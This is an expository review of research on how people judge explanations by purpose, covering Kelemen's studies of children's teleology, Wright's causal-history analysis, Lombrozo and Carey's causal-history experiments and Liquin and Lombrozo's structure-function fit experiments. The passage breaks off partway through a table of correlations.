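# Structure-function fit and causal history as grounds for accepting explanations by purpose

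## What explanations by purpose are, and when they go wrong

A teleological explanation explains why something exists, or is as it is, by citing a purpose, function or goal. Examples are "kangaroos have long tails for balance" and "ovens exist for cooking". The word "teleological" comes from the Greek *telos*, meaning "goal" or "end". The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who held that why-questions have four kinds of answer, one of which is the "final cause", the purpose for which a thing is so. People constantly explain things this way, mostly without noticing. Some of these explanations are fine and some are plainly wrong, and psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about what makes the difference.

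A mechanistic explanation, by contrast, cites the parts or processes that produced the thing. Take the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar with an unusually long, thin middle finger. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2018) begins with two rival accounts of that finger. Biologists have watched the animal tap along logs to find grubs and then hook them out, so they say the finger is thin for extracting grubs. The Sakalava people say the aye-aye comes in through the thatch at night and uses the finger to cut a vein in a sleeping person. Both accounts are teleological. A mechanistic account would describe the genes that make the finger grow that way, or the natural selection that made such fingers common.

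Most researchers agree that the teleological and mechanistic accounts of an adaptation can both be true, and for the aye-aye they support each other. Ancestors with long, thin fingers got more grubs and left more offspring, which explains why the finger spread and justifies saying that it is for getting grubs. But a long, thin finger would suit either of the two proposed purposes, so examining the finger alone can't show which explanation to accept.

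Saying what a thing is for, or purpose attribution, is different from explaining the thing by its purpose. Someone who props a door open with a stone can say that the stone is for holding the door without claiming to explain where the stone came from. A teleological explanation is the stronger claim that the thing is there, or has its form, because of its purpose.

### A cause that seems to come too late

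The stronger claim has long looked suspicious. A kidney has to be in the body before it can filter any blood, so the philosopher Justin Garson asks how its filtering can explain why it is there, unless the future acts on the present. Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation. *Teleological Notions in Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reproduces the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's list of reasons why talk of purpose remains controversial in biology. Mayr included backwards causation, and thought such talk also seemed to assume a special life-force and to credit nature with a mind. The life-force and the backwards causation together made talk of purpose look incompatible with mechanistic explanation.

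For things that people do on purpose, the puzzle has a solution, which Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, credit to the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, writing in 1948. Suppose Aristotle crossed the road to get to the other side. His being on the other side comes after the crossing, so it cannot have caused it. But "to get to the other side" is shorthand for his intention to get there, which came before the crossing and could have caused it. The explanation holds even if he never reaches the other side, because he still intended to.

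The solution also works for ovens and clocks, since somebody had cooking or time-telling in mind before the object existed. It works for kidneys only if somebody had kidneys in mind too. For much of Western history people thought God did, and they explained climates, rivers and landforms the same way, as parts of a habitat God had designed for living things. People who don't assume a designer need some other way for the filtering to come before the kidney. The philosopher Larry Wright's 1976 causal analysis offers one, in which the useful effects of a feature help to explain why it is there.

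An unwarranted teleological explanation is one that scientists reject because the purpose it cites played no part in producing the thing. The standard example is "Rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them." The points may well keep animals off, but erosion and similar processes would have made the rocks just as pointy if no animal had ever lived, so keeping animals off doesn't explain why the rocks are pointy. Which explanations count as unwarranted depends on what one takes the causes to be. Aristotle thought that rocks fall in order to reach their natural place, which was reasonable given his physics.

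### Children, rocks and clouds

The pointy rocks come from the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, who took a philosophers' puzzle and ran experiments on how ordinary people think about it. When she began, the main view in her field was what she calls selective teleology, the psychologist Frank Keil's proposal that children, like adults, use explanations by purpose only for artifacts and the parts of living things. Keil had shown children either a plant or an emerald and asked which of two people gave the better reason for its being green. One cited a benefit, and the other cited "tiny parts" that mix to give the colour. Second graders chose the benefit for the plant and the tiny parts for the emerald, while kindergartners had no clear preference. Kelemen objected that the benefit given for the emerald, that being green "helps there be more of them", was oddly worded, because people don't talk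 about helping a stone. Children may have rejected the explanation because of that phrase, even if they had no objection to a stone having a purpose.

Kelemen's own proposal, promiscuous teleology, is that young children treat nearly everything as existing for a purpose and narrow this down only later. She traces the habit to their early understanding of what people do on purpose. In Kelemen (1999), *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, she had a puppet ask four- and five-year-olds and undergraduates what various things were for. She warned everyone beforehand that the puppet sometimes asked silly questions with no answer, and asked them to tell him when he did. Adults gave purposes for clocks, pockets and beaks. The children gave purposes for almost everything, saying that mountains were for climbing, clouds for rain and a lion for walking.

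A child who says that a mountain is for climbing may only mean that people climb it, which would attribute a purpose to the mountain without being a mistake. So in a second experiment Kelemen had two characters disagree about each object. One said that it was made for something and that this was why it was here. The other agreed that it could do various things but denied that it was made for any of them. The 24 children sided with "made for something" on 73% of trials about clouds and icebergs, compared with 33% for the 24 adults. For a bump on a mountain, the figures were 83% and 12%.

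Surprisingly, the adults said that tigers and other living things were "made for something" 69% of the time, nearly as often as the children (77%). Kelemen tentatively suggests that, when forced to choose, some adults felt that denying a tiger any purpose came close to denying the value of life. A few whom she questioned afterwards also hinted at religious convictions. Her explanation is plausible, but if so, the format can push people towards purposes, and it may have pushed the children too. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020) add in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?* that the choice is uneven, because "it is made for something" offers an explanation and "it isn't made for anything" doesn't.

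This objection doesn't apply to her study of older children, because both answers it offered were explanations. In Kelemen (1999), *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, first, second and fourth graders (about seven, eight and ten years old) and undergraduates, sixteen in each group, looked at pictures of extinct animals and of natural objects from the animals' habitats: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. When the question was why the rocks were so pointy, one answer was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other was a purpose, either to stop animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them or to give itchy animals something to scratch on. Participants picked the answer that made most sense to them, and could suggest their own.

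Kelemen then repeated the study with new participants, who first had a short lesson on how scientists think clouds form. The lesson described water warming, rising, cooling and gathering into drops, and did not mention what clouds are good for. The experimenter also asked everyone to think like a scientist. The table gives the share of trials on the rocks, sand, pond and stone in which each group chose the explanation by purpose.

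| Group | No lesson | After the cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First graders | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders | 57% | 44% |
| Adults | 11% | 11% |

The lesson made no statistically significant difference, but it makes it harder to argue that the children thought they were playing a storytelling game, one of Kelemen's own worries. The preference is clear in the two younger groups. The fourth graders' 44% is no different from guessing, and I would not read their 57% as much more than guessing, except that they did lean towards purposes that serve someone else, such as the scratching. The groups are small, and a seven-year-old who has never heard of sediment has little reason to find "bits of stuff piled up" convincing.

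### Schooling, hurry and habit

Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, examined whether people drop these explanations because they grow up or because they go to school. They gave Romani adults in Romania, only some of whom had been to school, a choice of explanations. For example, sand is grainy because bits of shell got broken up and mixed in, or because the grains keep it from blowing away. The more years of schooling people had, the less often they chose purposes for sand and other non-living things. Age alone does not seem to make people drop these explanations.

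Schooling may suppress the habit of accepting unwarranted explanations by purpose without removing it. Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, tested this by limiting the time people had to think. Undergraduates judged one-sentence explanations "good" (correct) or "bad" (incorrect) under a short time limit, a moderate one, or none. Some were unwarranted teleological explanations, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Others were controls that were false for a different reason, such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". The students under time pressure accepted significantly more of the false purposes, but made no more mistakes on the controls. If hurrying had simply made them careless, they would have made more mistakes on the controls too.

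Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, then tested physical scientists, who should be unlikely to accept false explanations by purpose because they explicitly reject purposes as explanations of natural phenomena and know the real causes. They compared the scientists with undergraduates, people from the Boston area and humanities academics with doctorates. Participants judged sentences such as "germs mutate in order to become drug resistant". Academics with doctorates accepted fewer false explanations than the other groups, but the scientists did no better than the humanities academics. The physical scientists, like the students, accepted more false explanations when they had to hurry. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that people explain by purpose by default, and that education suppresses this tendency but never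 replaces it.

Evidence from Alzheimer's patients supports the same conclusion. When asked why rain exists, healthy older people tend to say that water condenses into clouds and forms droplets, whereas Alzheimer's patients tend to say that rain exists so that plants and animals can drink. De Smedt and De Cruz suggest that the disease makes people lose access to the mechanistic explanations they learned at school.

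Researchers disagree about how general the tendency is. Chinese adults, few of whom are religious, also accept false explanations by purpose, and accept more of them when hurried, which counts against the idea that the habit comes from a Christian upbringing. But when researchers compared people in the United States with people in a Quechua-speaking region of Peru, the Americans gave more explanations by purpose for the traits and actions of living things, and adults gave more of them than children did. We would not expect this if everyone simply started out seeing purposes everywhere and schooling reduced the tendency. De Smedt and De Cruz think people use such explanations flexibly, depending on what other explanations they have available and on whether a purpose seems appropriate to them.

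The false purposes in these experiments are not a random sample. The sun's warmth does nurture life, and the ozone layer does protect the earth from ultraviolet radiation, which Chinese participants said was its purpose. The sentences are wrong only in treating these effects as the reason the sun or the ozone layer exists. Liquin and Lombrozo point out that adults quickly reject a sentence like "animals grow ears because they need to smell things", although it has the same form and concerns a body part, for which people usually accept purposes. So even if adults accept purposes by default, they do not accept every purpose.

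The adults in Kelemen's rock study were selective in a similar way. When asked about the bodies of the extinct animals, they preferred a purpose to a physical explanation 81% of the time if the purpose served the animal itself, such as having a long neck to grab at fish. They did so only 25% of the time if the purpose was social, such as having a long neck to hold up friends who were tired from swimming. Both purposes answer the same question about the same neck, so people must be using more than a rule that purposes apply to animals and not to rocks. When they accept one purpose and reject another, they might be judging by how the neck came about, how well it suits the job, or what some maker would have wanted.

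## The view that causal history decides

For Larry Wright, what matters is how the neck came about. In his 1976 book *Teleological Explanations* he argued that an explanation by purpose is a kind of causal explanation, and he set two conditions for it. Lombrozo and Carey state them for a thing X and a function F that is supposed to explain it. The explanation is acceptable when both conditions hold, and only then:

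- X brings about F, and
- the fact that X brings about F is the reason why X is there.

Eyes meet both conditions. Seeing is a consequence of having eyes, and people have eyes because eyes result in seeing. Ancestors who saw better left more offspring, so eyes spread and stayed. "We have eyes to see with" is therefore a good explanation. The conditions also hold for an intended action. Getting to the other side is a consequence of Aristotle's crossing the road, and he crosses because crossing gets him there.

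Holding up glasses is a consequence of having a nose. But people had noses long before anyone made glasses, and they would still have them if everybody had perfect eyesight. Noses aren't there because they hold up glasses, so this lucky benefit can't explain them. The explanation of pointy rocks by purpose fails for the same reason.

Before Wright, philosophers' definitions of a function were much more complicated. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, remembers them as "at least six lines long and four variables deep", and attributes their complexity largely to what philosophers then expected of an explanation. Hempel and others wanted an explanation to work like a proof, with premises that let one infer the thing to be explained. But nobody can infer that hearts exist from the fact that they pump blood. Wright required only that an explanation cite something that rules out some of the alternatives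 or makes them less likely, and the pumping of blood can do that.

His short definition lets in some odd cases. Suppose a small rock is propping up a bigger one in a fast stream, and the water would wash the small rock away if the big one weren't on top of it. The small rock is there because it holds up the big rock, so both of Wright's conditions hold, yet it seems silly to say that holding up the big rock is what it is for. Godfrey-Smith adapts the example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. Another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, avoids it by giving functions only to things that come from a line of copies, where what the earlier copies did explains why the present ones exist. Hearts come from earlier hearts in this way and the rock doesn't come from earlier rocks. The price is that some things an individual learns in its own lifetime no longer count, because they have no such ancestors.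 Godfrey-Smith thinks the price worth paying in biology. (Other philosophers define functions without any reference to history.)

### Causes that nobody intended

Wright calls a causal history that meets his conditions a consequence etiology ("etiology" means causal origin). In such a history, a feature is there because of an effect that features of its kind have. Lombrozo and Carey call the history a design etiology if someone intended the effect. For example, a hat has a design etiology if somebody dyed it a bright colour so that drivers would see it. Eyes have a consequence etiology, but they have a design etiology only if God designed them.

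Natural selection is the best-known process that gives things a purpose, in Wright's sense, without anyone intending it. Another is operant conditioning, in which an animal comes to do something more often because of what happened when it did it before. The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in a small puzzle box that they could open by pressing a bar or sliding a latch, and rewarded each escape with a bit of fish. The cats gradually got out faster. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* describes his view that escape and food automatically strengthened whatever response had come just before, without any sudden insight by the cats. So a trained cat presses the bar because pressing it has led to escape and fish, which meets Wright's conditions even if the cat has no plan.

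Philosophers disagree about whether this behaviour has a goal. Porpora, in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, argued that explanations by operant conditioning are not teleological. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (1985) defends the opposite claim, that some conditioned behaviour is goal-directed, as consistent with Wright's analysis. But it grants that the everyday idea of a goal seems closely tied to beliefs and desires, which is a reason to hesitate to say that the cat's behaviour has a goal.

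Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, objects from the other direction, denying that even intended human action has a consequence etiology. One possible reason for doubt is that if a cart knocks Aristotle down halfway across a road, getting to the other side isn't a consequence of his crossing, yet it is still why he set out. Koons (1998) words Wright's conditions in a way that helps here, requiring that the action *tends* to bring about the goal and occurs because it tends to. Crossing a road does tend to get people to the other side, even though it didn't in Aristotle's case.

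### Sally's caves

Wright tried to say when an explanation by purpose is legitimate. Lombrozo and Carey asked whether ordinary people accept and reject such explanations as he would.

The earlier experiments couldn't settle this. Kelemen, for instance, told people what sort of thing they were judging, such as a rock or an animal's neck, but not how it came to be that way. Sort and history usually go together, because artifacts have makers and body parts have evolved. So adults might have been judging by the sort of thing, or using it to guess the history. But features of the same artifact can have different histories. A teapot's handle is there for holding, but an accidental scratch on its spout isn't there for anything.

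There was also some evidence that people look for an intention in particular. Kelemen and DiYanni had found that children tended to accept purposes for the same things they thought somebody was responsible for. But they didn't try to separate design from other histories in which the effect helped to produce the feature.

Lombrozo and Carey therefore wrote stories that stated the causal history and gave them to 36 Harvard undergraduates. In one set of stories, Sally owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves, and the best caves are large enough to echo. In the design story, Sally enlarges all the caves so that they will echo more loudly. In the accident story, she enlarges them by mistake while reinforcing them for safety, and the tourists love the echoes.

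In the intermediate story, the tourists prefer the caves that echo, but Sally doesn't realize that the echo is the reason. She only notices that everyone prefers the larger caves, so she decides to enlarge them all. Lombrozo and Carey call this a non-intentional consequence etiology. A simpler name is "popularity story", since in every story of this type the maker copies what people like. Although Sally never intended any echoes, they helped to make the caves large, because without them large caves would not have been popular and she would have left the caves alone.

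Each story ended with a question, such as "Why are Sally's caves large?", and five possible answers. For each answer, participants said whether it was true of the story and addressed the question. If they accepted it, they also rated how satisfying it was, from 1 to 7.

Other stories were about satellite dishes whose large size makes them more sensitive, cats with large ears for hearing mice, and glow-in-the-dark hats, dogs' noses and dirt paths. Each student read three stories, one with each history and each about a different kind of thing (an artifact, an animal part, or a non-living natural thing). The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each type of answer, with the wording from the cave stories.

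| Answer | Design | Popularity | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" | 86 | 50 | 17 |
| Intention: "Because that's the way Sally wanted them" | 89 | 92 | 17 |
| Mechanism: "Because Sally enlarged them" ("accidentally", in the accident story) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| True but irrelevant: tourists go sightseeing | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| Irrelevant and perhaps false: Sally dislikes sandwiches | 0 | 0 | 0 |

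The answers about mechanism and intention, and the irrelevant ones, show that the students understood the task. The three figures for purposes all differ significantly from one another, so history mattered a great deal, although the caves echo equally well in all three stories. Among students who accepted the purpose, those who had read a design story also found it more satisfying (5.77 on average) than those who had read a popularity story (4.17). Only six students accepted a purpose in an accident story, so their average rating means little.

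The kind of thing being explained made no significant difference. The students accepted a purpose for the size of a cave about as readily as for the size of a cat's ears. But with 36 judgments for each kind of thing, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

Lombrozo and Carey admit that Sally's digging may turn the caves into artifacts, in which case all the stories are about artifacts and the study never tested natural things. But if being an artifact were enough to make people accept a purpose, they should have done so in the accident stories too, and they hardly ever did, even for ordinary artifacts like hats and tools. In one story, Carl picks up the wrong dye and ends up with hats that glow in the dark. Joggers buy them all, but most students still deny that the hats glow because that grabs attention at night.

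The wording may have encouraged the students to think about causes. Every explanation by purpose in the study began with "because", and none used wording such as "the caves are large *for* echoing" or "*in order to* echo". People may be less strict about a thing's history when they are asked what it is for.

### Why only half accepted the popularity stories

On Wright's analysis, the popularity stories should do as well as the design stories, since both have a consequence etiology, but they did much worse. Perhaps some students had trouble following the longer, stranger story and missed the role of the echoes. Perhaps some people accept a purpose only when somebody intended it. Or perhaps the popularity stories did worse because they describe such an unusual chain of events.

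Lombrozo and Carey ran a second experiment to check whether the students had failed to follow the stories. They gave 32 students two popularity stories each. In one, Fred is a genetic engineer who makes weed-eating gophers. His customers like gophers with pointy claws because the claws damage the roots of weeds as the animals dig. Fred doesn't know the reason, but he sees that pointy claws sell, so he gives them to all his gophers. After judging the usual answers, the students said whether it was true that Fred probably wouldn't have chosen pointy claws if they didn't damage roots.

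Most participants had followed the story. They called that statement true 81% of the time but accepted the explanation by purpose only 53% of the time. Even among those who rejected the explanation, 70% agreed that Fred wouldn't have chosen pointy claws otherwise. Thinking about the question didn't make them more likely to accept the purpose in the next story. They weren't guessing, since 28 of the 32 gave the same verdict on both stories.

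Only three students made the reverse mistake of accepting the purpose while denying that it had made a difference to Fred's choice. So nearly everyone who accepted a purpose thought it had played a part in producing the feature, as Wright would expect. But many people thought it had played a part and still rejected the explanation, which he would not expect.

If explanations by purpose depended on somebody's intention, people should accept them more often for animals that humans have bred than for animals that evolved in the wild. Lombrozo and Carey tested this on 36 students, half of whom read about each kind. An invented lemur eats bugs at night and has very large eyes. In one version, anthropologists feared that it would go extinct and bred the lemurs with the largest eyes, because these were better at catching bugs. In the other, the lemurs with larger eyes caught more bugs, lived longer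 and had more offspring. Participants accepted "because large eyes are better for catching bugs" 78% of the time after the breeding story and 94% of the time after the natural selection story. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if intention mattered.

Lombrozo and Carey mention that students may have accepted the natural selection version only because they had heard such sentences in biology class, or because they imagined natural selection as somebody choosing. The second possibility looks less likely, since nobody who read the natural selection story agreed that the eyes were large because the lemurs or the anthropologists wanted them that way. But these answers don't rule out the influence of biology class.

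The fourth experiment avoids it by making an unfamiliar process more familiar. Half of 72 people at Harvard read a single popularity story, such as the one about Fred's pointy-clawed gophers. The other half read two similar stories first. In one, Fred notices that gophers with a high metabolism sell best, without realizing that they eat more weeds. In the next, he notices that gophers with large noses sell best, without realizing that large noses help them smell which plants are weeds. These readers therefore knew how Fred's business worked by the time they read about the claws. Acceptance of the purpose was 58% for the people who read one story and 81% for those who read three.

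Reading about functions repeatedly might have made people more willing to mention them, so Lombrozo and Carey gave another 18 participants three accident stories in a row. Three of the 18 accepted the purpose, compared with three of the 12 who had read the same final stories alone in the first experiment. Repetition didn't make people more likely to accept a purpose that had played no part in producing the feature.

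This is the most important result after the cave study, but it is not very strong. The rise from 58% to 81% is eight more people out of 36. Acceptance of the mechanistic answer also rose, from 75% to 97%, so the extra stories did not help only the explanations by purpose. Lombrozo and Carey reply that the repeated stories showed every relevant cause to be part of a pattern, which is reasonable. But the 75% is odd, because in the first experiment 92% accepted the mechanistic answer after a popularity story, and Lombrozo and Carey could not explain the drop. If the people who read one story were for some reason less willing to accept explanations, that would exaggerate the benefit of reading three.

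A shorter report of the work, Lombrozo and Carey (2003), in *Teleological Explanation*, suggests how much such figures can vary. It has the same results for the cave study. But in the other two experiments, with 24 people in each, acceptance was 100% for one kind of selection and 83% for the other, and reading similar stories beforehand appeared to raise acceptance from 50% to 91%. The rise was much smaller in the later paper, which used a new comparison group instead of reusing the 50% from the first experiment. In 2003 Lombrozo and Carey explained the results by saying that people want the process to be familiar, but by 2006 they said that it must be general, meaning that it conforms to a predictable pattern.

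The last experiment was designed to explain why people differ. Thirty-six Harvard students read one popularity story and then rated how plausible a second one was, with the same maker and a different product. After the story about Carl's glowing hats, for example, they read that joggers also buy introductory yoga books from him, for the stretches. Carl doesn't know that the joggers are behind the sales, but he orders lots more of the books. Students who had accepted the purpose of the product in their first story rated the second more plausible, averaging 6.23 out of 7 compared with 5.50 for those who had rejected it.

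The people who accept these explanations may be the ones who think business often works this way. The difference is significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. Among those who accepted the purpose, how satisfying they found it also correlated moderately with how plausible they found the next story.

Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people accept a teleological explanation when the function helped to bring about the thing being explained, through a process that follows a predictable pattern. The evidence for the causal requirement is stronger, because the gap between 86% and 17% is large and people again rejected teleological explanations in the accident stories when these were repeated. The evidence for the pattern requirement comes from smaller differences. Nearly all the participants in the five experiments were students, most of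 them at Harvard, and each group that saw the same type of story had at most 36 people.

### Explanations that are useful next time

Lombrozo and Carey had not expected people to care whether a process follows a pattern, and they concede that the two requirements look rather ad hoc side by side. To explain why people do care, they propose that explanations serve to pick out information people can use to predict or change what happens in new cases. They call this proposal Explanation for Export.

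Their example is a forest fire. The fire needed both an unattended campfire and oxygen, but people explain it by the campfire. Every forest has oxygen, so mentioning it doesn't help anyone predict which forest will burn next. Mentioning the campfire does help, because only some forests have unattended campfires and those forests are more likely to burn. People who know this can also prevent fires by putting campfires out.

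Both requirements follow from this. To change what happens, you have to know the causes, so a function that played no part in producing the thing is useless. To predict what happens, you need causes that will matter again, so a function that mattered only through a freak chain of events isn't much use either. If Sally wants echoes, knowing that large caves echo gives you some reason to expect her to enlarge them. It gives you very little reason if she merely follows the crowd, unless you also know that the visitors are choosy about caves and that Sally copies whatever is popular without knowing why. Readers who had read about Fred's earlier gophers knew that sort of thing about him.

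Other researchers had suggested something similar, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote that an explanation feels comprehensible because we can transport its causal relationships to other situations. But Lombrozo and Carey proposed Explanation for Export to explain results they already had, and none of the five experiments asked anyone to use an explanation to predict or change anything. The closest task was rating how plausible the yoga books were. The proposal fits the findings well, but the experiments don't test it against a rival account of why patterns matter.

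The view that causal history decides helps explain why purposes seem so natural for clocks and kidneys and so strange for mountains, even if people care only about causes and patterns. Lombrozo and Carey argue that clocks come from design and kidneys from natural selection, both familiar processes in which a thing's effects help explain why it exists. Few such processes shape mountains. When one does, as when Sally enlarges her caves to follow the crowd, people are likely to see it as a one-off and will be reluctant to accept the purpose, even though it made a difference.

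On this view, if children and adults share the same standard, a seven-year-old who says that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them must believe that keeping animals off had something to do with how the rocks became pointy. The child would be mistaken about how rocks became pointy, but not about what makes an explanation acceptable. Lombrozo and Carey point out that this is a strong prediction, because it means that whenever two cultures disagree about purposes, they also disagree about causes.

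They don't commit to it. Studies of artifacts suggest that until about the age of five, children think about what a thing does without much regard to its history. If so, the standard itself changes as children grow up. Or children may start by accepting only purposes that somebody intended, and later learn to include those that come from natural selection. Before Darwin, hardly anyone had described a process that produced useful things without anyone intending them, and many adults still find natural selection hard to understand.

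The students in these experiments were told the causal history, but people usually have to guess it, as a child does when looking at a rock. Lombrozo and Carey suggest that the kind of thing an object is can serve as a defeasible cue to its history, meaning one that further information can overrule. For example, knowing that a feature is part of a teapot is a good reason to think somebody put it there for a purpose, unless you learn that it appeared when the teapot fell on the floor.

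## The view that good fit decides

Someone who knows that a handle belongs to a teapot can be fairly sure that the handle has a purpose, but the kind of thing it is doesn't settle which purpose. Nor does the kind of thing explain why people accept that animals have fur to keep warm but reject "animals grow fur because they need to smell things", since both explanations concern the same part of the same creatures. Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people go by structure-function fit, meaning how well a thing's form suits a given function. Fur consists of thin, soft, densely packed hairs, which are no use for smelling, so people can reject the smelling explanation straight away without knowing how fur evolved.

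Fit is a matter of degree. A butterfly's wings suit flying better than they suit controlling its temperature, so "butterflies have wings for flying" should seem the better explanation, even if temperature control had mattered more in the evolution of wings. "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is false, but oxygen suits breathing so well that it takes some thought to see the error.

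Further knowledge can lead people to reject an explanation that fits well or accept one that fits poorly. Earthworm tunnels let air into the soil very well, but someone who knows that worms tunnel to find food and avoid the sun will deny that they do it to aerate the soil. It is hard to see how fanning out his feathers would help a peacock to mate, but people will accept that he does it for that reason once they know how the courtship ritual spread among his ancestors.

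This proposal concerns how people judge explanations by purpose when they don't know a thing's history, as they usually don't. It is compatible with the view that such an explanation is correct only if the purpose helped to produce the thing. Fit is worth relying on when the history is unknown, because a form rarely suits a job well by accident. Wings, for example, are aerodynamic because natural selection favoured aerodynamic wings. But noses are well suited to holding up glasses because glasses were made to fit noses, and looking at the two together doesn't show which came first.

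Kelemen and her colleagues attribute the appeal of explanations by purpose to a default habit. Liquin and Lombrozo think these explanations are attractive because people can easily evaluate them by judging how well something suits a job. This would explain why adults accept some false purposes and quickly reject others. It would also explain why children and Alzheimer's patients accept so many. Both groups can see that something suits a job, but children know less about how it came about, and the patients have lost access to what they knew. Lombrozo first suggested the idea in the work on Alzheimer's patients, but nobody had tested it.

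Liquin and Lombrozo derived three predictions from it:

- People who learn what a feature is for should care less about the details of how it arose.
- How satisfying people find an explanation should depend on how good they think the fit is, more than on other things such as how useful the function is.
- People should accept a false explanation by purpose more often when the fit is good.

### Caring less about how it came about

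The prediction about details builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that knowing what a thing is for lets people predict and use it without knowing its mechanism. For example, someone who recognizes a strange object as an alarm clock can expect it to make a loud noise some hours after they press the right buttons.

Thinking in terms of purposes also seems to affect which events people call causes. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, uses an example in which a gunman fires at someone, a bodyguard rushes to intercept the bullet, and a bystander accidentally trips the bodyguard. The victim would have lived if the bystander hadn't been there, but nothing passes from the bystander to the victim as the bullet passes from the gunman. Some theories of causation count the bystander as a cause because the death depends on the bystander, and others don't because there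 is no physical connection. Lombrozo found that people who think about events in terms of mechanisms consider both dependence and physical connection, while those who think in terms of purposes go by dependence and care relatively little about physical connection.

Liquin and Lombrozo tested whether a purpose also makes people less interested in mechanistic detail when they judge explanations. They made up four animals: yugrens with large paws, tellops with thick fur, pomahs with sharp teeth, and spirks with speckled feathers. Each of 201 participants read one explanation of one of these features and rated how satisfying it was from 1 to 7, assuming it was true.

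The shortest explanation of the yugrens' paws gave only "the process of evolution by natural selection" as the reason. A longer one added that yugrens used to vary in paw size and that those with larger paws were more likely to reproduce. The longest added that paw size is partly heritable, so large paws became more common. Half the participants read versions that also gave the function of large paws, which are better for balancing on rocky ground.

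People found more detailed explanations clearly more satisfying when the explanations didn't include a function, but the amount of detail made no statistically significant difference when they did. Liquin and Lombrozo had predicted this, but the average rating for explanations with a function was already close to 6 out of 7, which left little room for more detail to raise it.

In their second experiment they avoided this problem by having 178 new participants compare two explanations. Anne explained one animal's feature briefly, for instance, and Beth explained another animal's feature in more detail. Participants rated whose answer was more satisfying, on a scale from −3 (a strong preference for the less detailed answer) to 3 (a strong preference for the more detailed one). Both answers included the same sort of extra information, which depended on the group:

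- a named function, such as keeping the animal warm
- an unnamed function ("thick fur serves an important function for tellops")
- filler about how differences in reproduction had gradually changed the population
- nothing extra

Across all four groups, people preferred the more detailed answer by an average of 1.53 points. The preference was weakest in the group that read about a named function. Compared with that group, it was 1.80 points stronger among those who read nothing extra, 1.42 among those who read the filler, and 0.70 among those who read about an unnamed function. The filler group didn't differ significantly from the group that read nothing extra, so extra text alone doesn't weaken the preference for detail.

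The result could also depend on how informative each answer was. Evolution by natural selection could explain almost any feature of any animal, so an answer that mentions nothing else is nearly empty, and any further detail improves it. A named function already adds something about this particular animal's paws, which may leave less for the detail to add. The filler doesn't rule this out, because it was as general as natural selection. But being told that thick fur serves some important function is hardly more informative than the filler, and it still weakened the preference for detail by 1.09 points compared with adding nothing.

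Liquin and Lombrozo were more concerned that a function might imply the mechanism. People who learn that large paws help yugrens balance on rocks may guess that yugrens with large paws left more offspring. They would then be taking the mechanism for granted rather than caring less about it.

They tested this in a supplementary experiment with explanations that nobody could guess from the function. For example, yugrens have large paws because they have the "YN5 gene", which leads to a protein and an enzyme that together cause large paws. The fact that large paws help yugrens balance on rocky ground doesn't imply any of this. Participants preferred the more detailed explanation by 0.92 points without a function, but by only 0.02 points with one. If the function had worked only by implying natural selection, it should not have changed this preference.

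Genes and natural selection both give an animal its large paws, but neither explains how the paws work, such as how the toes grip a rock. In *What is a 'mechanism'?*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) distinguish mechanisms that produce a thing from mechanisms that make it up, and suggest that whether people prefer purposes or mechanisms may depend on which kind of mechanism they are offered. They asked people, for example, about an owl that can twist its neck almost all the way round. Liquin and Lombrozo didn't test whether a stated function also makes people less interested in how a thing works.

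They don't claim that people who judge by purpose ignore mechanisms altogether. To see that a metal weight holds down paper better than a feather, a person has to know something about how weight works.

### Fit and its rivals

These results show that a function changes how people judge an explanation, but not that people judge the function by how well the feature's structure fits it. They might instead be influenced by how important the function is, or by whether the feature is good to have. The third experiment, with 161 participants, compared these possibilities.

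Participants again compared two explanations, one more detailed than the other. Most read explanations that included functions, and for each animal Liquin and Lombrozo used one function that suited the feature well and one that suited it badly. Yugrens had large paws for balancing on rocky ground (a good fit) or for detecting nearby predators (a bad fit). Tellops had thick fur for keeping warm or for spotting prey in dim light.

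After choosing between the explanations, the participants read that a trait fits its function well if its physical structure is particularly well suited to performing it, as a giraffe's long neck is to reaching high food and an opposable thumb is to grasping. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how well each feature they had read about fit its function. They also rated how good it is to have the feature and to perform the function, and how important the function is for survival, successful reproduction and attracting mates.

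Adding a function again weakened the preference for detail. Participants also tended to prefer the explanation whose function they thought fit better. For each extra point of fit in favour of the more detailed explanation, the preference for it rose by 0.28 points. Differences in fit accounted for 23% of the variation in preferences.

In the fourth experiment, run at the same time with another 141 participants, Liquin and Lombrozo replaced the features with meaningless phrases. Yugrens now had "gleebling loozoids" for balancing on rocky ground, and spirks had "dorastic mintels" for blending in with their surroundings. Participants had no way to tell how well these features suited their functions. If people judge explanations by the function alone, their fit ratings should no longer predict which explanation they prefer, and their ratings of the function's usefulness should predict it better.

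Instead, fit ratings still predicted preferences, although they accounted for only 11% of the variation. The table gives the correlation between each rating and people's preferences in both experiments, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What participants rated | Real features | Meaningless features |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between feature and function | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| How good the feature is to have | 0.35 | 0.16 (not significant) |
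| How good it is to perform the function | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Importance for reproduction | 0.35 | 0.21 |
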